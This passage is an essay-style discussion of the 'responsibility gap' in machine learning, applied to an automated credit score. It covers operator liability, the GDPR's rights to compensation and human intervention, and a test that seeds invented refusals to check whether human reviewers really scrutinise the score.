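The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for what the machine does. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee, and that neither the maker nor the user of such a machine can fully predict what it will do.

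The argument is more convincing about blame than about putting things right. An operator can't foresee which customers a score will wrongly reject, but it knows there will be some and uses the score anyway to save money. It is fair to make the operator pay to correct those mistakes without proof that anyone at the company behaved badly, much as an employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake that nobody foresaw. The GDPR also gives people a right to compensation when a breach of its rules harms them, and this doesn't require such proof either.

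CK's case shows little sign of a gap caused by learning. People decided how much the agency would tell her, and people decided to refuse the contract based on its assessment.

The GDPR's right to human intervention is supposed to give the customer someone who can change the decision. A reviewer who has two minutes for each case, sees only the score and may not overrule it does little for her and is mostly there to take the blame. To be useful, a reviewer needs the underlying data, any documents the customer sends and the authority to offer her the contract.

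A company can test whether its reviewers are really checking the score's refusals. If 1,000 reviews produce no changes, either the score is very good or the reviewers are simply approving its results. To find out which, the company can add invented refusals based on obvious mistakes, such as a debt dated before the customer was born, without telling the reviewers which cases are invented. If the reviewers approve those too, the score still determines the outcome.
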